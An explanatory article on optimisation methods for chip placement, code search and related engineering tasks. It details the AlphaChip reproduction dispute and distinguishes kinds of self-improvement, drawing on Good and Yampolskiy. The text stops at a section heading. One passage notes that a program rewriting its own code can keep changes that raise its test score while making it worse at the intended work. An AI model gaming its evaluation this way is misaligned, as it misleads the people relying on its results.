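# Narrow AI for engineering optimisation: chip design, storage allocation and engine efficiency, and whether these systems improve themselves

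## What an optimiser changes, and what self-improvement would mean

Engineering optimisation is the search for a design or setting that makes some measured quantity as large or as small as possible, such as the length of wire on a chip, the wait for stored data, or the work obtained from a given amount of fuel. Computers have done part of this searching since the 1960s, and machine learning now does a good deal of it. The systems used are narrow AI, meaning each handles a single kind of task, with a goal and a set of permitted choices that people fix beforehand. A few of them work on the chips and software that AI itself runs on, which raises the question of whether they improve themselves. The answer depends on what changes when such a system runs and what stays the same.

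### The parts of an optimiser

Every system of this kind has a set of choices (the arrangements it may propose), an objective (the number to maximise or minimise), an evaluator (the program, simulator or test bench that scores each candidate) and a search method that picks the next candidate to score. Kirkpatrick (1984), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, gives a similar list for one family of methods: a compact description of the current arrangement, an objective that combines the conflicting aims into one number, and a way to make small rearrangements. His example is the placement of circuits on a chip. He doesn't list the evaluator separately, presumably because adding up wire lengths is quick. For an engine on a test bench, the evaluator accounts for most of the expense.

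A toy version of chip placement shows the parts at work. Take three blocks, A, B and C, and a grid of two rows and three columns with room for one block per square. Three wires join A to B, and one wire joins B to C. Wires run only along rows and columns, so the distance between two squares is the number of steps sideways plus the number of steps up or down. The objective is total wire length, and smaller is better:

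cost = 3 × distance(A, B) + 1 × distance(B, C)

There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to place the blocks. Any two blocks are at least one step apart, so the lowest possible cost is 3 + 1 = 4, and 20 of the 120 placements reach it. Suppose the search starts with A, C and B side by side in the top row. A and B are then two steps apart and B and C are one step apart, so the cost is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7.

With 120 placements, a computer can score them all. Real problems have too many for that. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, arranged 98 chips on the 100 sites of one ceramic module from an IBM mainframe. The number of possible arrangements has 158 digits. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and the search method determines which ones.

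### Three search methods

The obvious method is to make small changes and keep the ones that help. Say the permitted move in the toy case is to slide one block into an empty neighbouring square. From the starting row only three slides are possible, and all of them make the layout worse: A down gives a cost of 10, B down gives 11, C down gives 8. A search that accepts only improvements stops right there, at 7. Simulated annealing gets past such dead ends by accepting a worse move now and then. If a move raises the cost by Δ, the program accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T, the "temperature", is a control number that the program lowers in stages. At T = 1 the slide of C, with Δ = 1, goes through 37% of the times it comes up, against 5% for A and just under 2% for B. Once C is out of the way, B can move left into the gap and the cost drops to 4:

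```
cost 7        cost 8        cost 4
A  C  B       A  .  B       A  B  .
.  .  .       .  C  .       .  C  .
```

At T = 0.25 the optimiser would accept the same slide of C less than 2% of the time, so by then the layout has almost stopped changing.

On the 98 chips, Kirkpatrick and colleagues had the program attempt 250,000 swaps, which took 12 minutes of mainframe time. The result had about 10% less estimated wire than the original design, and peak congestion was about 30% lower. In another test, they split a processor of about 5,000 logic gates across two chips. Runs that accepted only improvements ended with roughly 700 connecting pins per chip, while annealing ended with 353 and 321. Annealing takes longer, so a fair comparison gives the simpler method the same computing time, as Kirkpatrick did on random networks of 512 nodes. One annealing run took as long as about 12 improvement-only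 runs. The best of 12 such runs should be about two standard deviations better than their average, while annealing's result was five to ten standard deviations better.

Annealing needs a fast, inexpensive way to score candidates because it tries thousands of them. Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each evaluation takes hours or costs a lot of money. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, puts the usual limit at a few hundred evaluations and the usual problem at 20 adjustable numbers or fewer. The program first tries a handful of settings, often at random. It then fits a surrogate model, a learned stand-in for the slow experiment, which gives every untried setting a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. An acquisition function combines these two figures into a measure of how useful it would be to try that setting. The most common one is expected improvement,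 the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best score so far is 10. Setting P has a predicted score of 10.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and setting Q has 9.5 with a standard deviation of 2. The expected improvement is about 0.20 for P and 0.57 for Q, so the program tries Q, although its predicted score is lower. It then refits the surrogate with the new result and repeats the process until it reaches the evaluation limit.

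Reinforcement learning trains a rule for making choices, called a policy. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a policy as assigning a probability to each available action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a learning cycle in which the program observes the current state, takes an action, then observes the new state and a reward. In the toy case, the state is the grid with the blocks placed so far, the action is a square for the next block, and the reward could be zero until the last block is placed and then minus the wire cost. Training makes the choices in a run that ends in −4 more likely next time, relative to those in a run that ends in −7. The policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. AlphaChip, Google's chip-placement system, works along these lines, placing one large block at a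 time. Besides a layout, which annealing also produces, reinforcement learning produces a trained policy that engineers can try on the next chip.

### When the score is a stand-in

All three methods optimise the number the evaluator returns, which often isn't the number people care about. Chip designers want good power, performance and area (PPA), but measuring a placement's PPA means taking it through the rest of the design process, including the routing of every wire. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) explains that precise figures often require commercial tools and come at high cost. If each of the 250,000 swaps on the IBM module had needed an hour of evaluation, the run would have taken more than 28 years. Placement programs therefore use a proxy cost, a quick estimate in place of the slow true objective. The usual one is half-perimeter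 wirelength, which is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around all the points a connection has to join. For a wire between two blocks, this is the distance used in the toy case.

The toy case also shows how a proxy can mislead. Suppose A and B both run hot, and a chip with the two side by side has to run at a lower speed. All 20 of the lowest-cost placements put them side by side, while the starting row has C between them. The search has then worked correctly and cut the wire cost from 7 to 4, but produced a slower chip. One remedy is to add a penalty for heat to the objective, though a penalty only covers a problem that somebody has thought of. People have patched objectives like this from the start. Kirkpatrick and colleagues noted that the placements with the shortest wires may be impossible to wire up, because too many wires crowd into one region, and they added a penalty for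 crowding.

*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed more clearly how much this matters on real designs by carrying the output of six placement programs through to a finished design. It measures timing by slack, the gap between when a signal has to arrive and when it does; negative slack means the signal is late. On one open-source processor, AutoDMP, a placer that uses Bayesian optimisation to tune its own settings, needed 17% less wire than the default placer in OpenROAD, a free suite of chip-design tools, but its total negative slack was more than three times as bad. MaskPlace, a reinforcement learning placer, used the most wire of all and had the best timing. Wang and colleagues attribute AutoDMP's result partly to a later repair step, which added fewer signal-boosting buffers to its layout, and partly to the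 fact that the chip's speed depends on a few paths, which can be slow even when the total wire length is short.

Across the circuits tested, half-perimeter wirelength predicted the final wire length very well, but wire length correlated only weakly with timing. A proxy that takes even less computation, because it counts only the macros (large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays), predicted neither. The averages for macro placement are based on limited evidence, since only eight of the 20 circuits contain any macros and the whole test ran on one set of open-source tools.

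In *PPAPlace*, Chen (2026) describes recent benchmarking more harshly, reporting almost no correlation between the wirelength proxy and final timing, and worse PPA than the baseline from all six AI placers. If that refers to the same six placers, it overstates the case a little. In the averages of Wang and colleagues, MaskPlace beat the baseline by about 2% on total negative slack and about 10% on the number of late paths, though it did worse on power and area. Chen's own study of ten circuits does support the criticism of the proxy, since estimates made before routing ranked placements poorly by final timing. The best compromise between accuracy and computation came after global routing, the step that assigns wires to regions of the chip without fixing their exact paths. Chen therefore trains a surrogate model to predict the final PPA and uses its predictions to guide the placer, although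 these are still a proxy, if a closer one.

### Five cases

So far, everything that improved was a layout or a policy. Whether any of this counts as self-improvement depends on which part of the system changes, and the same block-placing program can be set up in five different ways.

The annealing program is a fixed solver. It improves the layout without changing its own code, and it starts from scratch on each new chip.

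If engineers gather new chip designs every year and retrain a policy on them, the policy's weights change between versions, but people decide when that happens and test each new version before anyone relies on it.

The program could also update its weights after every job while in use, without anyone having to start each update. People still write the learning rule, and they can limit it or switch it off.

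An optimiser can also help produce its own successor. If it lays out the chips on which engineers train the next model, or finds faster code for that training, the next model becomes cheaper or quicker to produce. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and revise code, is an example. People still have to check the result and run the training, and a new chip must also be manufactured.

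Lastly, a program can optimise its own source code by testing edited copies and continuing from those that score better. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, does this.

Four questions are enough to sort most systems: what changes, who or what starts the change, who or what approves it, and whether the changed part then produces the next change.

| Case | What changes | What starts the change | What approves it | Does the changed part produce the next change? |
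|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed solver | The solution | A user with a new problem | The user | No |
| Model that people retrain | The weights, between versions | Engineers | Engineers, after tests | No |
| Model that keeps learning in use | The weights, during operation | The program, on a rule that people wrote | Usually nobody case by case; limits set in advance | Only by shaping the data it learns from |
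| Tool that improves the hardware or software behind its own model | Chips, kernels or training code | Engineers who set the tool the task | Engineers | Indirectly, through the next model |
| Program that rewrites its own code | The program's code | The program, once people launch it | A test score, on tests that people chose | Yes |

The last column needs the most care because, during any reinforcement learning run, the updated policy makes the choices from which it will learn next, so in a loose sense the changed part always feeds the next change. But the algorithm that turns experience into new weights stays the same throughout. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls this "non-recursive optimization", a term he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for cases where one component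 optimises a different one. The test is whether a change ever reaches the component that does the improving.

The approval column matters because a program that rewrites its own code still needs an evaluator, and a score on a set of tests is a proxy cost like any other. The program can keep a change that raises its score but makes it worse at the work people wanted from it, just as the toy search kept the layout that ran hot.

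Large systems can also fall under several headings. A company may run a fixed solver inside a model that it retrains every month, on chips that an earlier model helped to lay out. It makes more sense to ask the questions about each component than about the company's AI as a whole.

### Good's explosion and Yampolskiy's three levels

The strongest version of self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. Yampolskiy quotes his definition of such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion"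 would follow. He doesn't define self-modification or self-improvement as such, and in his argument the machine builds a successor and doesn't need to change its own code.

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of change in software. Self-modification, in his usage, changes how a program's code looks without improving it. Computer viruses do this to avoid detection, and companies do it to stop rivals from copying their programs. Self-improvement, the weak form, tunes a program to its task or surroundings. His examples include genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions against a known measure of success. These gains come early and then taper off, and the underlying algorithm is unlikely to turn into a fundamentally more capable one. Recursive self-improvement, the strong form, requires that the system "gets better at getting better". Such a system could repeatedly replace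 its algorithm with a completely different approach, with each version better than the last at producing the next. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

His first level is narrower than necessary for classifying real systems, since it leaves no plain word for a program that changes itself and happens to improve. It is more useful to define self-modification as any change that a program makes to its own code or weights, for better or worse. His third level matches a definition still in use. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as growth in the capacity to improve, as opposed to better performance on a task. It also cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine as the strictest mathematical form of the idea, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps.

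A program can rewrite its own code without getting better at finding improvements, as one of Yampolskiy's examples shows. In it, a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by, say, 20% and the second by 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. This program passes the last of the four sorting questions, because each version produced the next. But it only became faster, and the speed didn't help it find further improvements. Assessing self-improvement therefore requires looking at the sizes of successive gains as well as what produced them.

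He also says that a system that gets more memory because someone bought it has not improved itself in the recursive sense; it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory. He separates direct recursive improvement, where the system makes all the changes, from an indirect form, where several AI systems, or people and AI together, make them. He wavers on the form that involves people. He calls scientists who build better AI with ever better software tools a limited version of it, then says one can't really speak of self-improvement because the scientists themselves stay the same. This leaves it unclear whether tools that improve the hardware or software behind their own models count as self-improving.

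Good and Yampolskiy differ most over where the process can start. Good's process starts only with a machine that already beats every human at everything. Yampolskiy guesses that the minimum would be something like human-level ability but doesn't exclude a weaker system, so his definition can be tried on existing software. They differ less than it first appears over what "self" means. Yampolskiy points out that little of the original code would remain after enough rewrites, and that the system is in effect building a different system to pursue the same goals, which is close to the successor machine Good describes.

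Good's short argument also depends on an unstated premise. A better machine leads to an explosion only if more intelligence brings a matching increase in the ability to design the next machine. Yampolskiy takes this premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls it the proportionality thesis. Yampolskiy also repeats Chalmers's worry that the qualities one can amplify may have nothing to do with skill at designing software. The connection is at least plausible for a general intelligence, but it is mostly missing for a program that places blocks on a chip, which can get much better at placing blocks without getting any better at writing placement programs.

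## Chip floorplanning by reinforcement learning

AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to build a program that learns from one chip to the next how to place circuit blocks. Google researchers developed it around 2020 to help lay out the company's AI processors, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It handles floorplanning, the stage of chip design that fixes where the large parts of a circuit go. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts beat those of human designers and that the program improves with each chip. Outside researchers who ran the public version found that simulated annealing usually reaches a lower proxy cost with a small fraction of the computing. The two sides have argued about this since 2022 and have published enough numbers to check some of the claims.

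### From circuit to layout

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the AlphaChip method in *Nature* in 2021, in the paper *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*. A chip consists of dozens of blocks, and AlphaChip works on one block at a time. It starts from the netlist, a list of the block's components and their connections. A TPU block has up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells, which are single logic gates.

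Placing millions of gates thousands of times would take far too long, so a program called hMETIS groups them into a few thousand clusters, with as few connections between clusters as it can. The macros and clusters are the nodes of a graph, and the connections are its edges. A graph neural network turns this graph into a list of numbers for each node that describes it and its surroundings. To teach the network which features matter, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained it to predict the scores of 10,000 finished placements.

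The program lays a grid over the block, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, and places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest because they are the hardest to fit in later. A filter rules out squares where a macro would overlap another or make the area too dense, and the program draws one of the remaining squares at random, according to the policy's probabilities. Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) tried training without the filter in *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up from Google and the University of Texas. The policy then took a very long time to learn not to stack macros.

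Once the last macro is down, a force-directed method places the clusters of gates. It treats each connection as a spring that pulls its two ends together, adds a repulsive force between overlapping clusters, and moves everything a little way along the resulting forces, over and over. The layout is then complete enough for a score. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which an engineering journal accepted in December 2025, weighted the proxy cost like this:

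proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate, scaled to a small number. Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires crowd into the busiest squares. For BlackParrot, an open-source processor with 220 macros, AlphaChip's layout in a 45-nanometre manufacturing process had a wirelength of 0.066, a density of 0.755 and a congestion of 1.053. With density and congestion each weighted by one half, the sum is 0.066 + 0.3775 + 0.5265 = 0.970, which matches the total Cheng and colleagues report.

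As in the toy case, the reward is the negative of this cost, −0.970 here, and it arrives only after the last macro is placed. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method's low sample efficiency, meaning that it learns little from each layout it tries. On BlackParrot, the method receives one number as feedback on 220 decisions.

When training ends, engineers hand the macro positions to a commercial design tool, which places the individual gates and routes the wires. Mirhoseini and colleagues note that such a tool can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one placement, and training needs tens of thousands of scored examples, so they use the proxy to score placements during training.

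### What Google reports

In the Nature tests, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained a policy on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. They then fine-tuned it for each of five new blocks, training it further on that block alone for up to six hours. They describe the results as "superior or comparable" to human layouts on all key metrics.

The results in the paper's table are a bit more mixed than that. Compared with the production layouts by Google's engineers, AlphaChip's worst timing violation was smaller on all five blocks. Total negative slack, the sum of the violations, was better on two and worse on three. Power was lower on three blocks and wire was shorter on three, mostly by a few per cent. The clearest gain was on the second block, with 16% less area and 12% less power, though its total negative slack rose from 98 to 170 nanoseconds. RePlAce, an academic placer that moves all components at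 once by treating them like electric charges, ran in under an hour but produced layouts for three of the five blocks that were unusable by the paper's limits on timing and congestion.

*Google TPU*, Müssig's report for the German technology site heise, covers further results that Google presented at the Hot Chips conference in 2023. Of 37 blocks, the AI placed 26 better than a human, 7 equally well and 4 worse. It took 24 hours to place one block, compared with six to eight person-weeks for experts, and its layout used almost 3% less wire. The pictures Google showed as proof were heavily blurred.

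By 2024 Google had used the layouts in three generations of TPU, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the post that gave the system its current name. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) counts 10 layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium at tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Google also used seven layouts in its Axion processors, and the chip company MediaTek built on the method for its own chips.

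They also describe a blind comparison from May 2020 that is probably the best evidence in Google's favour. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. Human layouts came second overall. Using final metrics avoids the proxy cost, but Google has never released the layouts or the measurements, and says that vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

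### The dispute

The first detailed challenge was "Stronger Baselines", a manuscript by Google researchers and outside co-authors, which argued that the Nature tests had used a weak version of simulated annealing. Slides by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues date its appearance to 28 March 2022. "Stronger Baselines" gave annealing two extra kinds of move, a simple rule for the starting layout and the same computing time as reinforcement learning. Annealing typically did better on 17 public circuits from IBM. Google had declined to approve the manuscript for publication. According to Goldie and colleagues, an internal committee found that the experiments did not support the conclusions, and a one-line script produced much better reinforcement learning results than those in the draft.

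Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego then tried to reproduce the work in the open. Google had released its code in January 2022 under the name Circuit Training, but without its annealing program, and with two key parts available only as binaries, which people can't easily read. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), the team wrote their own versions of the missing parts and tested the method on new public examples. Annealing, human designers and a commercial placer all did better than Circuit Training. The team also found that the code used rough positions from a commercial tool to shape its clusters of gates, a step the Nature paper had left out. Without those positions, the final wire was up to 10% longer.

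*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combined these two studies into a broader attack. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published an expanded version in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. He argued that placing macros one at a time on a coarse grid is a handicap, since the program can't go back and move a macro, as annealing can. He also pointed out that the proxy cost contains no timing measure, so any gain in timing might be luck. He suggested that Google might be trying out its own method in TPUs on blocks where a worse layout does little harm.

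Markov's article also repeated allegations of fraud from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues reject the allegations and cite a court declaration in which a Google investigator stated that the employee had said he had no evidence. Nature put a warning on their paper in September 2023 and removed the warning a year later, when it published an addendum by Goldie and colleagues. They say an editor had told them that little needed correcting. Markov replied that the addendum addressed none of his main concerns.

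Most of *That Chip Has Sailed* is about the San Diego study. (Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence.) Its main objection is that the San Diego team did no pre-training, which it compares to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. It also objects that the team used less computing power than the Nature runs, with 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors (GPUs) instead of 16. It says training stopped too early in the four cases with published training curves. It also objects that the test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

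Few of the people involved are neutral. Goldie and colleagues complain that Markov disclosed neither that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines" nor that he worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Andrew Kahng, the senior author in San Diego, led the work on RePlAce, which the Nature paper claimed to beat. Given these conflicts, it helps that the next round consisted mainly of experiments.

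### The rerun

For the updated assessment, Cheng and colleagues went through the objections and changed the tests.

| | Nature tests (2021) | San Diego tests (2023) | Updated tests (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | On 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released weights, compared with training from scratch |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training on the target chip | Up to 6 hours | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations |
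| Manufacturing process | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

The computing power is still half of Google's in two rows of the table. Cheng and colleagues defend this by citing a 2022 paper by Google engineers, which recommends a setup with 8 GPUs and finds that adding more data-collecting processes speeds up training without improving the result. Cheng and colleagues compensated by training for longer.

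They also improved simulated annealing. Their program runs 80 searches in parallel and, nine times during the run, copies the best eight over the rest. They limited the run time to about 12 hours. The test chips were Ariane (133 macros, all the same size), BlackParrot, and MemPool Group (324 macros). They tested each chip design in three manufacturing processes, for nine cases in all, and used a commercial tool to complete every layout, including all the wiring.

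Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in 6 of the 9 cases. The three exceptions were all on MemPool Group, the largest design, where the time cap left annealing with the fewest steps. Annealing also produced shorter final wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip in 7 of 9 cases. According to the paper, AlphaChip had better total negative slack in 6 of 9, although the paper's table seems to support 5 at most. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on the final metrics in 5 of 6 cases.

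The timing result is hard to interpret because timing varied so much between runs. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same 7-nanometre version of Ariane. The proxy cost hardly changed, staying between 0.934 and 0.965, but total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. Across ten annealing runs with different random seeds, it ranged from −37 to −141 nanoseconds. With that much spread, a win on a single run is weak evidence that one method has better timing. Some of the AlphaChip runs also failed to learn anything, even when an identical run on the same machine succeeded.

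Google has released one of its 7-nanometre test cases, another version of Ariane. AlphaChip reached a cost of 0.761 on it, better than the 0.787 in Google's public results, which suggests that the San Diego team ran the system properly. Annealing reached 0.750. On a version four times the size, with 532 macros, AlphaChip reached 0.707 in 189 hours and annealing reached 0.693 in 10. The addendum had stressed that Google uses AlphaChip on blocks of more than 500 macros, and this larger version is the nearest public equivalent. Annealing's cost was only 1–2% lower in the two cases, a much smaller difference than the one in running time.

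The new tests supported Google on one point. Changing or removing the initial positions from the commercial tool no longer made the final layouts worse, which matches what Goldie and colleagues had reported for a TPU block. The undisclosed use of those positions therefore probably doesn't explain AlphaChip's results.

### A lower cost and a longer wire

BlackParrot at 45 nanometres shows that the proxy cost can be a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality. Cadence makes the commercial placer in the table. CPU-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran, with each GPU counted as ten CPUs.

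| Placement by | Proxy cost | Final wire (metres) | Total negative slack (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 896 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 2.6 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.3 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | – |

Annealing has the lowest proxy cost but the worst timing of the five. The best timing comes from the human layout, which has the highest proxy cost. The commercial placer has the third-lowest proxy cost, but it has the shortest wire, 20% less than annealing, and needs only about 1/8,000 of the computing that AlphaChip does.

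The three parts of the cost, wirelength, density and congestion, explain how this happens. The wirelength estimate was quite accurate: it was 0.050 for the commercial placer, 0.054 for annealing and 0.066 for AlphaChip, which ranks them in the same order as their final wirelength. But wirelength makes up only about 5 to 7% of each total, so density and congestion decide the ranking, and the commercial placer did worse on those. Density and congestion are meant to flag layouts that a tool can't route, but every layout here was routed without rule violations, so annealing had been optimising against a problem that didn't occur.

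Other weights would have changed the ranking. The Nature paper uses a weight of 0.01 for both density and congestion. If its three measures use the same scale as those in the released code, which isn't certain, the commercial placer would come out very slightly ahead of annealing. Google engineers advised the San Diego team to use 0.5 for density, but Goldie and colleagues say the weights probably need adjusting for older processes like this one. That is a reasonable objection to the comparison, and it also means that people have to know what a good chip in a given process looks like before the optimiser can search for one.

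Cheng and colleagues checked the proxy more generally by finishing 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.40 between proxy cost and final wire length but only 0.09 between proxy cost and total negative slack. At 0.09, the two rankings agree on the order of about 55 of every 100 pairs of layouts, compared with 50 by chance.

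Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this test because it left out layouts with a high proxy cost, and the new test also leaves out those above 1.0. The objection is fair, since a proxy may be good at separating terrible layouts from decent ones. But a trained policy or a long annealing run spends its last hours choosing among decent layouts, where this proxy helps least with timing. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* lists other things a good placement depends on, such as the power supply and the clearance around each macro, and favours learning the reward from layouts by human experts.

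### What outsiders can't check

None of this shows that Google's claims about its TPUs are false. AlphaChip may well have beaten the TPU engineers' layouts, but annealing might have beaten them too. Google's figures from Hot Chips and its deployment record compare AlphaChip only with people. Outside researchers cannot run annealing on the same blocks and compare the results, because Google has not published the five Nature test blocks, the 20 pre-training blocks or the human layouts. Markov says that "Stronger Baselines" was written with access to TPU blocks, but its public results cover the IBM circuits.

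The two sides disagree on whether the code is open. Goldie and colleagues call it fully open-source, saying that anyone can run it and that every line of the learning method is public. Cheng and colleagues wrote that as of November 2025 neither the data nor the code was fully available, and that they knew of no published independent reproduction of the Nature claims. Google's researchers had a similar complaint about the 2023 study, saying they had asked more than ten times for the files behind its 45-nanometre results. The San Diego team has since put its data and scripts online, though the results for the proprietary 12-nanometre process appear only in scaled form.

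Markov also worries about the weights that Google released in 2024, because without the pre-training data nobody can rule out that it included a test circuit. Any such overlap would have helped AlphaChip in the updated tests and cast serious doubt on a win, but annealing still had the lower cost in most cases.

Google's current version may also be better than the one in these tests. Jiang and colleagues replaced the force-directed step with DREAMPlace, a faster program based on RePlAce, and reduced wire length by about 2% on four confidential blocks. Google now recommends this option. Cheng and colleagues left DREAMPlace out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the method in the Nature paper, but they published a few separate runs with it online.

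### Does it improve with each chip?

Google DeepMind claims that AlphaChip produces good layouts and, more significantly, that it becomes "better and faster as it solves more instances" of the task. Annealing can't do this because it is a fixed solver. If the claim holds, AlphaChip's computing disadvantage could shrink over the years.

A policy can learn at least something from earlier chips that helps it with new ones. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a pre-trained policy that immediately put the macros near the edges of a new chip and left an open space in the middle for the gates. A policy that started from scratch had to learn this arrangement. In the Nature tests, untrained policies still had a worse cost after 24 hours than pre-trained ones after 12. Mirhoseini and colleagues also pre-trained policies on 2, 5 and 20 blocks and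 tried each on the same new block, and the cost fell as the number of blocks went up. This is the right experiment for the claim, but they ran it on a single test block from their own private data and measured only the proxy cost.

Later evidence on pre-training was less encouraging. Google said in its instructions for Circuit Training that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the published ones. This is partly why the San Diego team skipped pre-training in 2023. Markov cites the 2022 paper by Google engineers as showing that pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time but did not improve the layouts.

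The updated tests are clearer, and they are more favourable to Google than either critic suggests. On Ariane, the smallest design, the released weights made little difference. Policies with and without pre-training took about equally long to reach a good layout, and their final costs at 12 and 7 nanometres were within 2% of each other. Pre-training helped more on the larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool Group. Five of the six cases there allow a clear comparison, and in those the pre-trained version's cost was 8 to 15% lower. Its final wire was shorter in all five, at 33.2 metres instead of 47.8 on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, and its timing was better in four. On the enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, training from scratch failed while the pre-trained version worked. Most of these results come from single runs, but the differences in cost are many times larger than the variation between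 repeated runs on Ariane. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that the 2023 study had tested a weaker system, although the stronger one still lost to annealing in most cases.

Experience with 20 TPU blocks therefore carries over to unrelated processors. It is much less clear whether a 21st block would add anything. When Cheng and colleagues pre-trained their own policies on altered copies of MemPool Group, training worked with three or four copies but failed with five or seven. They suspect that larger sets need more computing or more iterations than Google's published recipe provides. Their policies, though trained on near-copies of the target, also did worse than Google's, so more varied training data seems to help if training still works with it.

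Google's production record can't settle the question. Over three TPU generations, the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 15 to 25, and Google says AlphaChip's lead over human designers grew too. But other things changed over the same period. Goldie and colleagues mention that it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust, and growing trust alone would raise the number of layouts in use. Engineers also revised the public version of the code between August 2022 and February 2025. They quadrupled the penalty for impossible placements, cut the number of practice layouts per training round from 1,024 to 256, and reduced the limit on the size of each weight update to a tenth.

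Learning changes AlphaChip's weights during pre-training and during the hours of fine-tuning on a new block. Google's engineers choose the practice blocks, start the training and decide whether to use the layout. They also write the learning rule, the cost formula and the grid, and the policy cannot change any of these however much it practises on chips. AlphaChip therefore fits the earlier table's category of a model that people retrain.

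## Language models that search for better code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for code, whereas AlphaChip searches for layouts. People give AlphaEvolve a working program and a way to score programs. Language models then rewrite the program repeatedly, and the scores determine which versions the next rewrites build on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year after the launch, lists uses in TPU design, caches and data storage. Google has also applied the method to job scheduling and to the training of its Gemini language models. Outside researchers have rebuilt the method and had good results with it, though much simpler searches often do about as well for the same money.

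### The loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to supply: a starting program, an evaluator and, optionally, background on the problem. Special comment lines in the starting program mark the parts that may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. The marked code can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number, as long as the whole program runs. After that the loop is short:

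```
database = starting program and its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    pick a parent and some other programs from the database
    prompt = task + these programs + their scores
    edit   = language model's reply to the prompt
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    score  = evaluator's result for the child
    offer the child and its score to the database
return the best program
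```

The model normally replies with passages of existing code and the new code that should replace them. Novikov and colleagues used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, the model sees each prompt once and can't test its edit before submitting it. AVO, which NVIDIA presented in March 2026, replaces this single reply with a coding agent that can run and debug its edit first.

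AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older techniques to keep its programs varied. If it kept only the highest-scoring programs, the prompts would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. MAP-Elites sorts programs into bins by traits and keeps the best in each bin, so that a short program competes only with other short ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. Island models run several populations in parallel and let them exchange programs only occasionally.

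FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind, worked on a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of replies from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of replies.

### A packing rule in three generations

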